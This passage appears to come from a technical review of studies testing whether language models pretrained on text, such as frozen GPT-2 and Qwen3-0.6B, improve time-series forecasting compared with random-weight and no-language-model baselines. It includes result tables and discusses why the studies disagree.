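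The table gives the squared error of the frozen version on the seven unfamiliar datasets. The last column is for a model that contains no language model.

| Dataset | GPT-2, pretrained | GPT-2, random | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 1.015 | 1.655 | 1.447 |
| Solar | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.287 |
| AQShunyi | 0.612 | 0.679 | 0.638 |
| CzenLan | 0.274 | 0.342 | 0.311 |
| ZafNoo | 0.547 | 0.548 | 0.512 |
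| NASDAQ | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| PEMS | 0.256 | 0.270 | 0.275 |

The model with frozen GPT-2 beats the one without it on six of the seven datasets, with a median reduction in error of about 12%. On the ten familiar datasets, it wins on six and loses on ETTh1, ETTm1, Electricity and Traffic, and the median reduction is only about 3.5%.

Pretrained weights have a lower squared error than random ones on all 17 datasets, but random blocks are a weak baseline here because they usually do worse than no blocks at all. Qiu and colleagues appear to have frozen all of GPT-2, including the layer norms, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments random blocks depended heavily on trained layer norms. When GPT-2 was trained too, starting from pretrained weights did better than starting from random ones on 12 of the 17 datasets.

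GPT-2 also received English prompts with background on each dataset and statistics of the recent past. Removing the prompts made the forecasts worse, especially on unfamiliar data. Some of the advantage may therefore come from GPT-2's ability to read English, which a random model lacks and which isn't evidence about attention on numbers.

Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining helps most when a series drifts, meaning its later values follow a different distribution from its earlier ones. They confirmed this on synthetic series in which they controlled the drift. They also trained a router that sends each token either through GPT-2 or around it. With frozen pretrained weights, the router sent between 65% and 84% of tokens through GPT-2 on unfamiliar data, but only 14% on Electricity. With random weights, the share on unfamiliar data fell to between 14% and 26%. But the router also sent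 78% of ZafNoo's tokens through GPT-2, even though the model without GPT-2 forecasts that dataset better.

### Reading time series out of text

Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, studied what a language model can contribute to forecasting before it is given any numbers. They asked whether the 28-layer model Qwen3-0.6B, when given ordinary text, already produces internal states that vary over time as real time series do.

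They ran 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the frozen model. For each token, they joined the states from all layers into one vector h of 28,672 numbers and applied the same linear map to every token:

y = w · h + b

Each passage becomes a series of 512 numbers, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No passage has a correct series to match, so training rewarded the map for producing something close to any of 128 real series drawn from a collection of 10,000, and penalised it for giving different passages similar frequencies.

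The decoded passages matched 686 different real series. The average squared distance to the nearest match was 0.67, and 0.72 on new passages. For rescaled series with correlation r, this distance equals 2 − 2r, so the correlations were about 0.67 and 0.64. The resemblance is moderate, given that each passage could match any of 10,000 series.

Roger and colleagues then tested all four combinations of pretrained or random weights with real text or random tokens. For a fair comparison, they took the same number of best matches from each combination. Dashes mark combinations with too few different matches.

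| Weights and input | Best 4 matches | Best 54 | Best 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, text | 0.254 | 0.350 | 0.441 |
| Random, text | 0.383 | 0.721 | 0.971 |
| Pretrained, random tokens | 0.330 | – | – |
| Random, random tokens | 0.412 | 0.755 | 1.004 |

According to the paper's text, random weights combined with real text produced only 54 different matches, but the table has a result for 200, so one of the two must be wrong. The gap in quality is large either way. Only pretrained weights combined with real text gave series that were both varied and realistic.

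The probe shows that some combination of the model's states drifts and repeats somewhat like real data, perhaps because a passage's topic changes slowly. But it turns text into series, so it doesn't show that the blocks do anything useful when they receive a series. Roger and colleagues also forecast the second half of 500 real series by finding the decoded passage that best matched the first half. The average error was 16% lower than when repeating the last known value, but the method was more accurate in only 37% of cases.

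Their second measurement, gradient coherence, bears on the conditioning view. Bai and colleagues had found that frozen language blocks raise it in vision models. Roger and colleagues computed the gradient g for each of 32 series separately and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

coherence = average of cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) over all i ≠ j

The pretrained model had high coherence from the first step. The random model's coherence stayed near zero until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and its loss began to fall only then. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of learned structure and initial weight statistics. Shuffled weights would have been a useful control.

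The speed-up is how many more steps a fully trained, randomly initialized model needs than the pretrained model to reach the same error. The table also gives forecast errors after 128 steps, first for the pretrained model and then for a randomly initialized model with the same parts trained. The errors are CRPS scores, which rate a whole range of predicted values, and lower is better.

| Trained parts | Speed-up | Error, 1 step ahead | Error, 64 steps ahead |
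|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.8 | 49.5 / 151.8 | 119.0 / 168.9 |
| LoRA on attention | 5.2 | 20.1 / 154.5 | 137.2 / 171.4 |
| LoRA on attention, input and output | 3.4 | 22.5 / 50.7 | 138.8 / 137.9 |
| Input and output only | 2.3 | 59.6 / 111.6 | 141.5 / 141.3 |

The last row of the table shows the frozen design. Pretraining still speeds up its training, but far less than when the blocks can change, and at 64 steps ahead the early advantage over random blocks is gone. ARIMA, a classical statistical method, had lower errors than every model in the table, with 11.9 at one step ahead and 116.6 at 64.

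The main text says that pretrained models reach lower error, but the appendix reports that pretrained and randomly initialized models end at similar error by step 4,096, whichever parts are trained. This is true even when the blocks are frozen, so random blocks with trained input and output layers eventually forecast about as well as blocks pretrained on text. The architecture and the input and output layers seem to be enough to reach that final error.

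One finding points towards a reused operation. In the frozen version, Roger and colleagues switched off a head in layer 1 and the feed-forward part of the same layer. Switching off both at once hurt forecasts of periodic series more than the sum of their separate effects. On text, the same parts mattered most for repetitive passages. *Borrowed Geometry* looked for this kind of match between text and new data, but Roger and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model and one seed.

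### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict disappears when we compare pretrained weights only with random weights in the same architecture.

| Study | Training data | Blocks | Effect of pretraining on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, CALF | one dataset | frozen | slightly lower error in 14 of 16 comparisons |
| Tan and colleagues, CALF | one dataset | trained | about even |
| Qiu and colleagues | 55 datasets | frozen | lower squared error on 17 of 17 datasets |
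| Qiu and colleagues | 55 datasets | trained | lower squared error on 12 of 17 datasets |
| Riachi and colleagues | many datasets | trained | lower error to the end of training |
| Roger and colleagues | 152 datasets | both | faster, with similar final error |

Pretraining helps most consistently when the blocks are frozen, which makes sense because training can't improve random weights that are frozen. But a frozen language model can outperform the same model with random weights and still be unnecessary. Tan and colleagues mostly compared language models with small trained replacements, which are much harder to outperform than frozen random blocks.

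Even pretraining on time series adds little to some frozen models. In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) tested seven frozen time-series models on classification. Pretrained weights beat random ones by 2.6 percentage points on average, and after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant for only one model. ROCKET, which trains a simple classifier on random convolutions, had higher average accuracy than all seven. Time series seem to suit random features unusually well, so a high score from frozen GPT-2 is weak evidence of what it learned from text.

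Dataset size explains part of the remaining disagreement. Electricity and Traffic have about 8 million and 15 million values, and on both, Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from the language model, nor did Qiu and colleagues with their frozen version. ETTh1 has about 120,000 values, and Zhou and colleagues found a large benefit when using a tenth of them. But size can't be the whole explanation, because ETTh1 and ETTh2 are equally large, yet frozen GPT-2 helped Qiu and colleagues only on ETTh2, which drifts more.

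Whether the test data are familiar probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues had already trained models on one dataset and tested them on another, where frozen GPT-2 had an average error of 16.4, compared with 17.7 for PatchTST. N-BEATS, a forecasting network with no language pretraining, had a lower error of 15.2. Qiu and colleagues' larger gains on unfamiliar data also suggest that familiarity matters, although their prompts make it unclear how much of the gain comes from processing numbers.

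The disagreement over final error is harder to resolve. Riachi and colleagues found a lasting gap and Roger and colleagues found none, though three researchers worked on both studies. The studies used different language models and data, and Roger and colleagues ran only one seed. Training both models on the same data until neither improves, with the learning rate tuned separately for each starting point, would show whether text pretraining changes the final error or only how fast training reaches it.
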